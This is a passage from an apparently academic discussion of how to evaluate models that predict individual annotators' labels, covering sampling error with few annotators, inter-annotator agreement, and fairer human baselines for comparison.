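The distance between predicted and observed shares is hard to interpret when few people label each text. If 70% of people would mark a value, the share among three random annotators differs from 0.70 by 0.21 on average. A model that predicted the population's share perfectly would still appear to be off by that amount. With 24 annotators, as in the data from Golazizian and colleagues, the average difference would be about 0.07.

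### What agreement means for these models

Agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform when given only the text, but this limit doesn't apply to a model that is also given the annotator's identity. For a model that predicts individuals' labels, agreement shows how well one person's label predicts another's. When agreement is low, information about the annotator can improve predictions more, provided that the annotators are consistent.

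By this measure, the model with linear maps scores well above human annotators, but the comparison favours the model. Its F1 on the ten virtues and vices ranges from 0.51 to 0.69, while the kappas for the Twitter corpus imply an F1 of roughly 0.23 to 0.41 between two annotators. The annotators gave their own reading of each tweet instead of predicting a colleague's, and the model had seen thousands of the colleague's labels. A fairer human baseline would be a person who studies an annotator's past labels and then predicts new ones.

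Another useful comparison is how often annotators agree with themselves when they label the same texts again some weeks later. This would help separate noise from stable differences, which Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge their method can't do. Like agreement between people, though, it wouldn't be a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy, because a model can exceed it by predicting the answer that a person gives more often.
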